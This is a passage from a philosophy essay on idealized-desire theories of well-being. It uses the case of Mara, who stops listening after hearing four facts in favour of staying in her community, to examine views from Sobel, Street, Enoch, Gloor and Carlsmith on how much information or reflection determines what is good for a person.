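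We could also spread the knowledge over several advisors. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* considers a parliament of versions of a person who have developed along different paths, and who vote and bargain over what the person should do. No member has to live every life, so nobody needs amnesia. But no member can compare all the lives, and some may misjudge their own. The result also depends on who gets a seat. A parliament with nine Maras who stayed and one who left would probably vote differently from one with the numbers reversed.

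In *Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern thinks that Sobel's argument demands too much because it requires a judge who never errs, and no ethical theory could meet that standard in every case. The essay also reports a more direct reply by Anton Tupa, who argues in a 2006 dissertation that an advisor can judge a life from facts about it without taking the point of view of the person living it. A commenter on the essay suggests that when informed versions of a person disagree about which of two lives to recommend, the lives may just be incomparable for that person.

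Allowing the advisor to err makes sense if the advisor is a way of estimating what is good for Mara, which is the role the parliament was designed for. But an idealizing subjectivist uses the advisor to define what is good for Mara, so the advisor cannot be wrong about it. Incomparability is easier to accept, though it would mean that in some of the hardest choices, perhaps including Mara's, full information would not establish that staying is worse. The objections do not prove that an advisor with complete knowledge is impossible, but they show that each attempt to construct one leaves out part of some lives or brings in a standard for comparing them that does not come from the information.

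### Learning that takes lifetimes

Loeb largely agrees with Sobel but adds more practical objections, which Gwern summarises. A person would need many lifetimes to learn enough about every possible life, and their judgements might keep changing as they learned more. Brandt makes the task smaller by counting only available information, but Loeb replies that this makes a person's good implausibly relative to the science of their day.

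Suppose the community's well contains a mineral that slowly poisons people, and no scientist in Mara's time can detect it. Her desire to drink from the well survives Brandt's test. A woman with the same body and desires is born a century later, when scientists can detect the mineral, and her desire to drink the same water fails the test. It is very odd to conclude that drinking the water was good for Mara and bad for the other woman.

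Gwern answers the complaint about time by saying that human limits on memory and lifespan need not apply to an ideal advisor. The laws of physics allow many kinds of mind besides the human one, so a mind that could absorb all this information is at least possible. That seems right, but it strengthens Rosati's worry, because Mara has less reason to regard the advisor's wishes as her own the more we enlarge its mind.

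This difficulty arises from two intuitions. One is that a person who knows more is better placed to judge. The other, which Rosati makes a requirement, is that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. These intuitions conflict for someone who settles early, because the facts they lack may be the ones that would make them someone with different concerns.

### Asking for less information

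Murphy (1999) draws the most drastic conclusion, that a desire-based theory of welfare should not appeal to idealized information at all. If what people actually desire is good for them, there is no need to imagine what a fully informed advisor would want for them.

This view still allows that some choices are mistakes. If Mara wants to stay only because she wants to be healthy, and the elders' story about illness outside is false, then staying frustrates a desire she already has. But if she wants the community's life for its own sake, then on this view her ignorance of other lives is no objection to what she wants, and her early settlement needs no defence. Many philosophers find such results too permissive. Heathwood notes that quite a few writers regard defective desires as a decisive objection to theories based on actual desires. Informed-desire theories still have supporters, including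 Fumagalli (2025) in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*.

Shemmer reaches a requirement between the two by asking how the advisor is supposed to choose. A man can want his neighbour to sweep their shared path for reasons unrelated to the neighbour's good, and an advisor could want things for the actual self in the same way. Requiring the advisor to be benevolent would be circular, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, which is what the theory was meant to define. Shemmer requires that the advisor have good reasons for the advice, and that the actual person, or someone they reasonably trust, could in principle see the justification for it.

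If I am about to drink petrol that I think is gin, my advisor can meet this condition, because evidence about the glass is public and I already want to live. But suppose I am in the mood for an action film, see a perfectly good one and hate it, when I would have loved a drama. My advisor knows this from having had the experience. Before I went in, nothing anyone could have told me would have justified changing my mind. So the advisor could not reasonably have wanted me to want the drama, although we naturally think it would have been better for me. Shemmer concludes that the only coherent version of Railton's account bases a person's good on their present desires, or those they have good reason to adopt, and on information that is in principle public. Anyone who finds this too narrow must abandon the account or revise their intuitions about well-being.

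Mara's advisor could pass Shemmer's test when correcting the story about illness, since the health of people who left is a matter of public record. The advisor would have much more trouble conveying what it is like to choose one's own work. Another of Shemmer's cases is more worrying. A bigot's informed self comes to respect the people he hates, but the bigot would conclude that this self had been bewitched and that anyone who agreed with it was lying or perverse, so nobody he trusts could convince him. If Mara trusts only the elders, and the elders trust only one another, much of what her advisor knows is excluded in the same way. A community that teaches its members to distrust outsiders can thus lower the standard for counting them as informed. Shemmer's condition that the trust be reasonable may prevent this, but then we need to know what makes trust reasonable for someone who has heard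 only one side.

### How much information is enough

If full information is impossible, every end point that a person can reach falls short of it, and Mara at (4, 0) differs from the best-informed person alive only in degree. Anyone who claims that she stopped too early then has to explain how much information would have been enough. They have to do this without first deciding which choice is right, because otherwise "enough" only means enough to reach the answer they already approve of.

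We could say that Mara has enough information when nothing she has yet to learn could reverse her choice. This is better than counting the facts she knows, because we can divide facts up as we please. That nobody who left regrets it could be one fact, or three hundred facts about three hundred people. Suppose eight facts favour staying, twelve favour leaving, and a simple majority decides. Mara then has enough information once she has heard nine facts for leaving, because only eight favour staying. That may happen after nine facts or as late as after seventeen. She can never reach this point for staying. If instead sixteen facts favoured staying and four favoured leaving, she would need to hear five for staying, so at (4, 0), with four heard for staying and none for leaving, she would be one short.

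This definition doesn't require full information, but it depends on how the facts are weighted, so it is less neutral about what Mara should value than it appears. In the version with sixteen facts for staying, suppose that one of the four facts for leaving is that people outside choose their own work. This counts for 1 to Mara, but it might count for 14 to someone who had lived that way, which would bring the case for leaving to 17 against 16. Five facts for staying are enough by Mara's present weights, but even all sixteen are too few by the other weights. Her present weights were shaped partly by ignorance, and using the weights she would have with enough information would be circular, because enough information is what we were trying to define. Calling one set of weights correct would assume the kind of independent value that subjectivists reject.

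Experience raises a similar difficulty. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the scheme for AI that *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* discusses. Commenting on that piece, he observes that addiction would make him think heroin was a wonderful idea, and he does not want that to count as a reason for anyone to give it to him. Most people would agree that the addict's craving is a corruption, not an insight. Yet a year outside could also leave Mara with strong desires that she doesn't have now, and the elders might describe those desires in much the same way. We can insist that a person learn only facts about the craving or the outside life, without acquiring the desire itself. This treats both cases alike, but it also gives up the vivid first-hand experience that made informed desires look authoritative.

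Norlin mentions a more modest standard that he thinks Rosati might accept, under which full information means everything a person is capable of knowing. Mara fails this standard because she could have heard the other sixteen facts and read her brother's letters. But a woman who knew no more than Mara might meet it if her community were on an island with no boats. It is also unclear what counts as something Mara is capable of knowing, since she could perhaps have found out which life was better by spending ten bad years outside her community.

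We might give up looking for a threshold and only compare states. One state is better informed than another if it contains every relevant fact in the other and at least one more. On this ordering, (8, 12) is better informed than (4, 0), and we can see this without assigning weights. Mara and her brother are harder to rank, since each knows things the other does not. A better-informed state may also be further from the fully informed verdict. Suppose that, in the version with five facts, Mara learns them in the order L S S L L. Leaving is ahead after one fact, staying after three, and leaving again after all five, so she would agree with her fully informed self after one fact but not after three.

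More information usually helps if the order is random. The majority among the facts Mara has heard matches the majority among all five in 60% of cases after one fact, 70% after three and 100% after five. Decision theorists have proved that, under certain assumptions, a person choosing by fixed values cannot expect to do worse by looking at free evidence first. Given a person's weights and a fair supply of facts, both results let us call one stopping point more reliable than another. But they don't settle when Mara should stop, because the longer she listens, the longer she has to put up with the misery of wavering. How much of that misery is worth bearing for a more reliable answer is a question about what matters to her. To answer it, a subjectivist would consult her attitudes, including her approval of the rule that stopped her at four.

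## The view that a person's own standards of reflection decide

If Mara's attitudes determine how much wavering is worth bearing for a more reliable answer, they may determine the rest of her procedure too. On this view, we idealize people by the standards of reflection they already accept (their procedural attitudes). Mara followed her rule exactly, so her values at (4, 0) are her idealized values, and staying is good for her. The sixteen facts she never heard do not count against this, because her standards did not require her to hear them.

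### Why accept her end point

Anyone who wants Mara to use a different procedure has to explain what makes it better, and a subjectivist cannot appeal to independent values. Carlsmith considers borrowing standards from science, such as a preference for simple theories, but asks why standards that work there should carry over to questions of value. He has the same doubt about giving the idealized person more empathy or having them decide calmly. We cannot learn from facts about the world whether to prefer a calm judgement to a passionate one. A subjectivist is therefore left with the person's own preferences about how to reflect.

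It also seems wrong to hold people to a good they could never care about. Carlsmith imagines a fully informed version of himself, which he thinks would need something like a galaxy-sized brain. This being shows him its ideal world, in which light bounces around tiny mirrored machines for a purpose he lacks the concepts to understand. It warns him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake. Although the being developed from his own mind, he cannot tell whether it has discovered something precious or gone badly wrong. He also asks whether someone deciding whether to put down a dog should consult a galaxy-brained version of the dog. Presumably they should not, and a natural explanation is that such a mind might no longer care about anything the dog cares about.

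Mara's procedure easily meets Rosati's requirement that a person's good connect with what that person cares about, because every step relies on standards she accepts. Even some theories that require a lot of information also draw on a person's own standards. For example, coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's scheme for guiding AI, relies partly on what people would want if they were more like the people they wish they were.

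### Street's coherent eccentrics

Sharon Street's *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?* (2010) presents constructivism as the view that a claim about reasons is true if it follows from within the practical point of view, the standpoint of someone who already values things. Constructivists disagree about how much follows from the mere fact of valuing something. Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, thinks that practical reasoning commits everyone to the categorical imperative, from which we can derive specific duties. Street, who sides with Hume, thinks it commits people to very little, so that their reasons depend on the values they happen to have.

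A few formal requirements remain. If someone knows she can reach her brother only by boat and, with that fully in mind, sees no reason to take the boat, she has not really judged that she must visit him. But no particular aim is compulsory, and Street is a constructivist about reasons for belief too, so a duty to gather evidence would have to come from within Mara's own standpoint, like any other duty.

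Critics of such views imagine people who are perfectly coherent but value terrible or absurd things. Allan Gibbard's Caligula wants above all to make others suffer, and pursues this without error. Derek Parfit describes a hedonist who cares about his pleasures and pains except those on future Tuesdays, so he would choose agony on a future Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Street calls such people ideally coherent eccentrics. In a 2009 paper defending the hedonist, she accepts that they have reason to do what they do, and argues that this sounds less absurd once we imagine them in detail.

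*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post criticizing her argument, explains that the details matter. The man's preferences might change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he bitterly regrets having scheduled a painful operation for that day. In that case his earlier and later selves are in conflict, because the earlier ones are trying to make the Tuesday self suffer. Or he might remain indifferent on Tuesday, in which case his selves agree.

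People who cut off inquiry can resemble either version of this man. If Mara burned her brother's letters each morning and lay awake each night wishing she had read them, she would be in conflict with herself. The contented Mara has no such conflict, so she may seem to be another coherent eccentric.

Mara has overlooked sixteen facts, whereas nobody can point to one that Caligula has overlooked. This matters if we work out what follows from her values using the facts as they are, as Street does, rather than as Mara believes them to be. If Mara wants to be healthy and the well is poisoned, she has a reason not to drink from it even if no scientist can detect the poison. Similarly, if she wants whichever life would suit her best and that life is outside, her standpoint does not support staying.

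Street also rejects the usual account of constructivism, on which claims are true because a certain procedure would produce them. For her, a claim's truth depends on whether it follows from the person's standpoint. Mara's rule produced the answer that she should stay, but on Street's account that does not make the answer true.

Closed inquiry can still be coherent, though eccentric, if a person values it for its own sake. Carlsmith's self-modifier may want above all to live with a certain picture of the world, true or not. If so, no fact about him or his surroundings would show that he is failing to get what he wants. Mara, however, uses her rule to find out which life is best for her, and facts can show that the rule does this badly.

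What follows from a person's standpoint may be less clear than this suggests. Schwartz and Velasco (2019) argue that even an ordinary claim, such as that Ann has reason to buy a calculator, does not follow from either Ann's own practical point of view or that of a generic agent. If they are right, Street needs a better account of how a person's standpoint yields reasons before constructivists can say whether Mara has reason to stay.

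### A different role for idealization

On Street's theory, people's attitudes are corrected by working out what those attitudes commit them to, and no one has to learn anything. In a talk on subjectivism, Dale Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, argues that both critics and defenders of idealizing people's attitudes have overlooked how different the roles of idealization can be. He thinks the basic idea of subjectivism requires idealization, but not in the way most subjectivists suppose.

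This general claim leaves open what the right kind of idealization is. One possibility is to ask which of a person's attitudes really represent what they value. Suppose Mara was exhausted and angry with her brother when she said she wanted to stay. We could discount that wish without telling her anything new about life outside. A subjectivist has an obvious reason to make this correction, since the theory is about what Mara values and a passing mood may misrepresent it. But if the wish to stay expresses her lasting outlook, the correction leaves her at (4, 0).

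### What a person can lose by reflecting

In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Lukas Gloor, who was then writing a series on moral anti-realism, argues that more reflection is not a safe choice for everyone who is unsure how to reflect. He distinguishes conservative reflection, which a person can be fairly confident will not drastically change their thinking, from open-minded reflection, which might replace even their firmest convictions. Mara would be reflecting conservatively if she considered whether to teach or farm within the community, and open-mindedly if she let a year outside change what she wanted from life.

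Gloor rejects the argument, a kind of wager, that everyone should defer to open-ended reflection. According to this argument, if most good ways of reflecting lead to the same values, people who cling to their present convictions miss out; if those ways lead to different values, all the outcomes have equal standing, so nobody loses by reflecting.

Gloor replies that people with firm convictions do have something to lose. A simple inequality shows why. Let *c* be the probability that good ways of reflecting converge, and *g* what Mara could then expect to gain by deferring to them. Let *d* be the probability that open-ended reflection would replace her convictions if there were no convergence, and *l* how much she would lose by this, judged by the convictions she has now. Deferring is worthwhile when

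*c* · *g* > (1 − *c*) · *d* · *l*.

For a person with no firm convictions, *l* is zero, and any chance of convergence is reason enough to defer. If Mara could lose as much as she could gain and *d* is 1/2, deferring makes sense only if *c* is above 1/3. If she could lose three times as much as she could gain, *c* has to be above 3/5. Carlsmith replied that greater confidence does seem to favour conservative reflection, but that people who are very unsure of their values might reasonably choose it too.

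Gloor's argument assumes that the person is not making an easily identifiable mistake. He distinguishes avoidable pitfalls in reflection from unavoidable judgement calls. He doubts that the right answers will eventually stand out to people who reflect under good enough conditions, and expects them to keep facing difficult choices with no guarantee that they are reasoning correctly. After hearing all twenty facts, Mara might still have to decide how much to care about worship and how much about choosing her own work.

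At (4, 0) she may have made mistakes of both kinds, or neither. Believing a false story that everyone who leaves falls ill is a pitfall, and so is forgetting that most of the people she has listened to stayed. Whether to risk a year that could change what she cares about is a judgement call. Gloor's argument supports her if she declines that risk, but she still needs to check the story about illness. Her strong convictions are also poor evidence that she has avoided the pitfalls, since hearing only one side would make them strong too.

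### Carlsmith's objections

Carlsmith doubts that people's actual attitudes about reflection can play this role, partly because those attitudes can conflict. Mara approves of her rule, but she may also admire her grandmother, who never made up her mind until she had heard everyone. Telling Mara to choose between the two rules by the best procedure would be like telling a group that cannot agree on a voting system to vote on it using the best system. Defenders seem to hope that people already have a definite procedure for working out their values, and that idealization only lets them finish it. But the way someone would choose to reflect might depend on the weather, their breakfast or the order in which they read certain books, and it takes a lot of interpretation to separate a procedure from such accidental influences.

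The best reply is that an answer can be vague and still be useful. Some people are clearly bald, even though nobody can say exactly where baldness begins. Carlsmith allows that hardly any of the selves he could plausibly become would devote themselves to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him. People who disagree about voting systems can still agree to reject one under which everybody loses. This reply works well for brick-eating but less well for Mara's choice. With eight facts for staying and twelve for leaving, she should stay by her own rule and leave by her grandmother's, and she may take both rules seriously.

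Even if Mara's procedural attitudes all agree, it is unclear why they should outrank everything else she values, the problem Harriet's case raised. Carlsmith makes a similar point about consistency, which people can value without wanting it to eliminate every other value that conflicts with it. A defender might answer that Mara needs procedural attitudes to settle conflicts among her other values. Her wish to stay and her wish to see the sea compete for the same years, and she would never decide without some way to choose between them. But this need doesn't show that procedural attitudes must always prevail. A club also needs rules for making decisions, and its members can still change the rules when they dislike the decisions.

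Treating procedural attitudes as final also puts them beyond criticism, which Carlsmith thinks misdescribes how people reason. Suppose you approve of a way of balancing principles against intuitions, and then discover that it would make you abandon something you cherish. You might abandon what you cherish, but you might instead conclude that the method is flawed.

A subjectivist can reply that something about the person has to set the standard, and that this part of the person will be infallible in a harmless sense. One commenter on the essay thinks even the word "infallible" is out of place here, as it would be for someone's taste in food. But Mara's rule is not much like a taste, because she relies on it partly to learn something, and people can be wrong about whether a method will teach them what they want to know.

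A more promising reply is to give up the fixed ranking, so that Mara's other attitudes can count against her attitudes about reflection. This answers the worries about priority and infallibility, and it still lets her own standards decide. But once all her attitudes count, they may not support stopping at (4, 0).

### What Mara already cares about

Suppose Mara wants, for its own sake, to have true beliefs about her family. She would be dismayed to learn she had been wrong about her brother for thirty years, even if the mistake had made her happier. She believes he is miserable outside. He writes to say that he is not, but she follows her rule to stop listening, so she leaves the letter unread and keeps her false belief. We can criticize this without bringing in any standard of our own, because following her rule conflicts with her own desire for true beliefs.

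The criticism applies beyond her family, because Mara can hardly find out how her brother is without learning something about life outside. Suppose his letter contains one of the twelve facts in favour of leaving. Her count goes from (4, 0) to (4, 1) and her lead falls from four to three, so under the same rule by which she stopped listening, she must now start again. Of the fifteen facts she has not heard, four favour staying and eleven favour leaving. She will settle on staying only if, at some point, she has heard one more of the four than of the eleven. When *a* facts on one side and a larger number *b* on the other arrive in random order, the chance that the smaller side is ever ahead is *a*/(*b* + 1), which here is 4/12. So after reading the letter, Mara has a two-thirds chance of deciding to leave.

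A defender of her rule can point out that Mara also values peace of mind, and ask why truth should come first. If procedural attitudes have no automatic priority, neither does a wish for truth. So the conflict doesn't prove that she should read the letter, but it does mean that her approval of the rule is not enough to make (4, 0) her ideal. The case for reading the letter is stronger the more she values the rule as a way of getting the right answer. A devout Mara might not even treat her own standards as final, since she thinks the community's life is good because it pleases God, not because she approves of it, and she would want to be corrected if she were wrong.

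A wish for true beliefs counts against deception but may not count against plain ignorance. If Mara has no opinion about how her brother is, her ignorance frustrates only a different wish, to know how he is.

The reply fails altogether for some people. Carlsmith's self-modifier may have no desire for truth that could count against his plan. Other people want the truth only about matters unrelated to the question they have closed. A farmer may insist on accurate beliefs about his crops and his children's health, and be glad never to test his beliefs about the origin of the world. Still others may care about the truth now but choose a procedure that removes this concern along with their curiosity. The procedure conflicts with the attitudes they have before it starts but fits the ones they have afterwards, so the verdict depends on which attitudes we consult.

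The reply also fails if Mara has already weighed the conflict. She admits that her brother may be happy, and wishes she knew. But she remembers what wavering did to people around her, and decides that she would rather risk being wrong about him than go through that herself. She has consulted all her attitudes and ranked peace first. If her own standards decide, she should leave the letter unread, even if reading it would have led her to a life outside that she came to love.

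## Two views on which no reflection procedure settles what is valuable

A realist can object directly to leaving the letter unread. If a life outside is better for Mara, it is better whatever she thinks now or would think after any amount of reflection, and a rule that keeps her from finding this out is a bad one. Carlsmith also denies that reflection settles what is valuable, but he doubts that there are facts of this kind to find. He thinks Mara herself has to decide how far to trust the conclusions of any wiser version of herself.

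### Enoch's watch

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks why anyone who thinks attitudes make things valuable should want to improve the attitudes first. He compares attitudes to a watch, which we have reason to improve only because it might get the time wrong. His question is whether ideal attitudes explain true values or true values explain ideal attitudes. He does not deny that the two might always coincide, as a perfect watch always agrees with the time.

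Enoch presents this as a dilemma. Subjectivists have a natural reason to defer to people's actual desires, but doing so gives hopeless results, as when someone longs for a marriage that would make her miserable. Idealized desires give better results, but the obvious reason to prefer them is that they are more likely to be right, which presupposes that there is already something to be right about. Enoch also thinks it is not enough for an idealizing theory to fit our judgements about cases, because we could in principle devise many theories that fit them equally well.

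Subjectivists can also appeal to ordinary practice. When we are unsure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully, and we trust the resulting desire more than the one we started with. Enoch replies that people do this because they tacitly assume, perhaps falsely, that values are already there and that a fuller picture helps reveal them. He concedes that a subjectivist can better justify idealization by openly proposing to revise our ordinary concept of value and keep only what is worth keeping. Sobel points out that several of the best-known subjectivists have presented their theories this way, which makes Enoch's conclusion weaker than it first appears.

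The challenge bears on the complaint that Mara stopped too early. Suppose there is an independent fact about which life is better for her, and each thing she hears has a 60% chance of pointing to the better one. If she stops when one side leads by four, she picks the better life about 84% of the time. If she waits for a lead of eight, she picks it about 96% of the time, but hears 37 things on average instead of about 13. A realist can therefore say that the second rule is more reliable, and how much longer it takes. But if the better life is by definition the one her rule selects, both rules are right every time, so a subjectivist who thinks she stopped too early needs a reason other than reliability.

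### Replies on behalf of subjectivists

Sobel offers such a reason, using the example of a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The tester might have the taster rinse their mouth between flavours, make sure they are equally hungry each time, and vary the order in case the first flavour mixes with the toothpaste. These precautions give the taster an accurate impression of each flavour, and the tester can take them without knowing which flavour should win. Similarly, the subjectivist idealizes Mara so that she has an accurate impression of each life before she chooses between them. The independent fact the procedure has to get right is what the lives are like, not which is better.

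On Sobel's account, a desire based on a false picture is not a desire for the thing as it is. If Mara pictures the city as a place where everyone is ill and friendless, her wish to avoid it responds to a place that does not exist. Subjectivists think that desires determine what is good for people, so they have good reason to prefer desires that respond to their actual objects. Sobel also doubts the charge that subjectivists choose their idealizations to get the answers they already want. Critics often complain that nobody can tell what a fully informed person would want, and it would be strange to rig a theory with a procedure whose results are unpredictable.

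Enoch also claims that actual desires are the natural starting point, because a person's good should not be alien to them. Sobel replies that people rarely feel alienated from what they would want if they knew more. Visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat without feeling that the answer threatens their identity. Some actual desires are more alien to the people who have them, as Harriet's sadistic desire is to her. Donald Hubin, whom Sobel discusses, avoids hypothetical desires by giving authority only to what people now want for its own sake. On his view, if Mara left and was disappointed, her disappointment would be a sign that the outside life had never been what she wanted. Enoch objects that this theory also favours some desires over others, which needs to be explained.

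*Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* rejects Sobel's argument. It begins by observing that philosophers who base value on our responses rarely count all of our actual responses. Sobel has a reasonable answer to the question of which desires should count for someone who already accepts that desires determine what is good for a person. A critic could object that a desire may fit its object perfectly without having any authority over what is good for the person. But that objection concerns whether desires should decide the matter at all, a larger dispute that Sobel deliberately leaves for another occasion.

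His answer supports only a narrow complaint against Mara: she knows the community's life at first hand but lacks an accurate picture of the alternative. If a truthful visitor had given her one before she stopped listening, Sobel's rationale would not require her to learn anything more, even if she were missing many other facts. The rationale also weakens if no one could have an accurate impression of both lives. Sobel himself says that an idealization loses its best justification if it cannot promise an accurate forecast. He recalls his earlier example of first kisses, in which someone who has had many can no longer experience one as a person who had never been kissed would. Unlike a taster who rinses their mouth between flavours, Mara cannot remove the effects of thirty years in the community before she tries the city.

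In *Normative Reasons*, Jurjako answers Enoch in two other ways. The first takes up the revisionary option through an analogy with colour. Suppose that for a tomato to be red is just for it to cause a certain experience in people who look at it. We can still require the experience to occur in suitable conditions, so someone who sees the tomato under an orange street lamp can be wrong about its colour. We can therefore hold that a property depends on our responses and still idealize those responses. The second answer is that ordinary talk about reasons does not assume realism, only that people can misrepresent their reasons. A theory that bases reasons on idealized responses allows for that too.

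The analogy shows that idealization and dependence on attitudes are compatible, but it helps less in choosing the idealization. People broadly agree that daylight is better than a street lamp for judging colours, and they can test this by sorting tomatoes. They have no comparable agreement about the conditions for judging a way of life. The elders might say that Mara sees most clearly after a week of worship, while her brother might say after a week away from it.

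### Faultless reasoning from a bad start

So far the realist has complained that Mara's rule is unreliable because it lets her stop after a few facts. But realists can also criticize people who don't stop early. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath (2010), in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?*, argue that someone could follow the method of reflective equilibrium perfectly, begin and end with an absurd moral judgement, and still not be justified in believing it.

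Suppose a man is certain from the start that it is wrong to speak to anyone born in winter. He looks for principles that account for this judgement and his others, and compares them with rival moral theories. The judgement about winter is one of his firmest, so when it conflicts with something else, he gives up the other thing. He ends with a coherent view that includes it, and he may have no false beliefs about seasons or births. More rounds of adjustment and more facts need not change his mind.

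Beisbart and colleagues' computer model would not protect him. Its score depends on how the agent's sentences fit together and how many of the initial commitments survive. If we replaced sensible sentences with absurd ones but kept the logical relations the same, the agent would take the same steps and earn the same score.

Defenders of the method can require more than coherence. Baumberger and Brun hold that enough of a person's resulting commitments must have some credibility independent of how well they fit with the rest. They also require the position to be stable between two pressures, a conservative one from the person's initial commitments and a progressive one from the goals of inquiry. The man who avoids people born in winter would fail the first requirement if nothing independently supports his odd judgement or the others he has rebuilt around it.

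This is a sensible repair, but it raises the question of what makes a judgement credible. A realist can say that some judgements are credible because the people who make them are responding to real values. A subjectivist might say that a judgement is credible if the person is confident of it after calm thought, but the man meets that condition, and so does Mara, who is confident that obedience to the elders is part of a good life. If obedience has no such value, she could hear all twenty facts, weigh them by this mistaken standard, and be wrong despite being fully informed. She could also stop at (4, 0) and be right by luck.

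A realist can go further and say that everyone might be wrong together. Even if every sensible way of reflecting led Mara to the same values, those ways of reflecting might share a fault. If all the watches in a town had the same faulty gear, they would agree with one another and all be ten minutes slow. Their agreement would be good evidence about the time only if we could rule out a shared fault.

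Carlsmith describes a stranger version of this possibility, in which some idea takes over every version of him on the way to full information, whatever they do to avoid it, and yet is still in some sense wrong. An idealizing subjectivist may have no way to call the idea wrong, because on that view, anything that all the idealized versions of a person value is valuable for that person. Carlsmith also finds the possibility hard to reconcile with Hume's picture, on which a fully informed mind could value anything.

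Some realists also cannot say that a convergence of ideal reflection might be mistaken, because they hold that ideal reflection always leads people to value what is truly valuable. Only realists who think even ideal reflection can be wrong about what is valuable can say this, and they have to accept that what is good for Mara might not motivate any informed version of her. Carlsmith dislikes this separation of value from motivation, though he describes his reaction as more a preference than a disproof.

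### Finding out

The main objection to realism is that it implies Mara may be wrong without explaining how she or anyone else could find out. We can check a watch against other clocks, and those clocks against the sun. But when we check one person's reflection about how to live, we mostly have only other people's reflection to compare it with.

Suppose the elders choose what Mara hears, so that each thing she hears has only a 40% chance of pointing to the better life. If she waits for a lead of four, she now picks the better life about 16% of the time, and if she waits for a lead of eight, less than 4%. Listening longer, which made her rule better when the chance was 60%, now makes it worse. A realist therefore cannot advise her to keep listening without some idea of whether what she hears is reliable.

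She can investigate part of this by ordinary means, for example by counting how many of the people she has listened to have ever lived elsewhere, or finding out whether the elders decide who speaks at meetings. But this would not tell her whether the things she treats as good in a life, such as obedience, really make it better. To measure how reliable her judgements about that are, she would need a set of cases in which she already knew the right answer.

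In discussing his essay, Carlsmith asks realists who place values outside the natural world why they expect our beliefs to match them. He thinks they can say little in reply except that the same problem may arise in mathematics. One reader replied that the lack of an answer is only weak evidence against realism, since people may not yet be clever enough to find one. That is a fair defence of realism as a theory, but it doesn't help Mara, who needs to decide about the letter in her lifetime. The comparison with mathematics is not very encouraging either. Mathematicians who disagree can usually find the faulty step by going through a proof together, but Mara and her brother might go through both lives together and still disagree.

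Other realists identify a person's good with something in the natural world, such as health or felt satisfaction. On this view, Mara could investigate her question by looking at how people fare inside and outside the community. But she could accept all the findings and still deny that felt satisfaction is what makes her life good. Carlsmith thinks the disagreement between these realists and subjectivists is mostly about how to use words.

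A realist would probably give Mara the same practical advice as many subjectivists, which is to talk to people who left, imagine the alternatives vividly, and reconsider her principles. Carlsmith used to think that this overlap made idealization a fairly safe policy whichever theory was true. He reasoned that ideal reflection would either find the true values or at least be the best attempt a person could make, and that it could not miss if idealized attitudes determine value. He has since come to doubt this. He now thinks that staying neutral between theories of value is harder than it looks, because they bear on particular moral questions in many ways. He is also more sceptical that "just do your idealization procedure" picks out anything well defined.

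### The circle and the advisors

Carlsmith's own view starts from a problem with always looking to an idealized self for the answer. He considers a simple theory on which something is good if a person would believe it to be good given full information, and not otherwise. Suppose Mara now has full information and asks whether communal worship is good. On this theory, the answer depends on whether she believes it is. But she wants to believe it only if it is true, so she must first find out whether worship is good, which is the question she started with.

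We can write the problem as two conditions. Let *G* be the claim that worship is good and *B* the claim that the fully informed Mara believes it is. The theory and her policy of believing only what is true give

*G* if and only if *B*, and *B* if and only if *G*.

The two claims can both be true or both be false. Neither condition favours one solution over the other, and no information is missing. Carlsmith notes that Mara can escape if she can bring herself to believe either answer, since the theory would then make her right. But she cannot form that belief by trying to conform to a standard, because the only standard is the belief itself, which she does not yet have. The same problem arises if the theory says that she should do whatever she would do with full information, and she tries to do what she should.

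The argument does not affect every idealizing theory. Desires often arise without anyone first asking what to desire. If the informed Mara simply finds herself longing for the sea, a desire-based theory such as Sobel's can start from that longing. Carlsmith accepts this. He offers the circle less as a refutation than as a sign that something is missing from an attitude to value he calls passive, a term he takes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. People with this attitude treat every choice as an attempt to match a standard outside the choice, even when the standard is another version of themselves. They can always ask whether that version is idealized enough, so they never arrive at anything they simply choose.

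Carlsmith contrasts people with a robot that has the goal of making paperclips written into its programming. Someone could learn what is valuable for the robot by reading that goal, without asking what the robot would want under ideal conditions. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such written goal. Their values, habits and ways of thinking are mixed together and partly in conflict. Idealizing subjectivists hope that this mixture already determines one outcome, as a seed might determine a tree. He suspects that for many people it does not, and that their own choices have to supply what is missing.

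Carlsmith thinks his version of subjectivism mostly reduces to two ordinary observations. People who already value something can make mistakes about how to get it, and people can choose how much authority to give to various procedures and to the attitudes of hypothetical beings. One of his friends was distressed that his idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of Harry Potter. Carlsmith replies that the friend does not have to accept that self's values. If he would become such a person under conditions he now calls ideal, that is one more fact about him, and he can decide how to respond to it. He would be free to refuse those values even if every idealization led to the same villain. Unlike a realist, Carlsmith does not base this on the possibility that the idealizations might all have missed the true values.

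Carlsmith uses a thought experiment about ghosts to illustrate how he thinks people should use their idealized selves. He starts with a ghostly version of himself that has unlimited patience and can leave his body, travel anywhere in space and time, and replay events with some detail changed. The ghost is alone, is not much cleverer than he is, and cannot alter its own mind. Carlsmith trusts it a good deal, partly because it is so much like him. If it told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen.

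Carlsmith then lets the ghost copy itself, use any technology, meet any possible person, and experiment with its own mind while other copies watch for trouble. It might build a parliament, a galaxy-sized brain or a whole civilization, and would eventually report what it had come to value. When Carlsmith treats this ghost civilization as the standard of what is valuable for him, the same problems arise as before. Two such civilizations that began almost identically might end up with very different values, and he would have to specify many details that seem arbitrary. He might also regret having tied his values to this thought experiment.

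He finds that most of this pressure disappears when he treats the ghosts as advisors. He can admire the brave and careful ones and try to see the world as they do. He can defer to them readily at first and less readily as they grow stranger. Eventually he can no longer tell whether they have gone wrong, and if he has to decide whether to follow them, his answer is closer to creating a value than discovering one. He can also listen to civilizations that did not grow out of him.

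Mara's ghost could sit in her brother's kitchen, watch the thirty years she would have had in the city, and return to tell her about them. On Carlsmith's view, she would have good reason to be curious, but what the ghost said would not bind her. One reader objected that people cannot choose among their ghosts from a neutral position, because who they already are affects which ones they listen to. Carlsmith answered that the ghosts were never meant to remove that problem, and that taking responsibility for the decision is still different from supposing that certain ghosts have already made it. The objection has some force in Mara's case, because her upbringing would probably make her trust a ghost who sounded like the elders.

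### Whether Mara could choose wrongly

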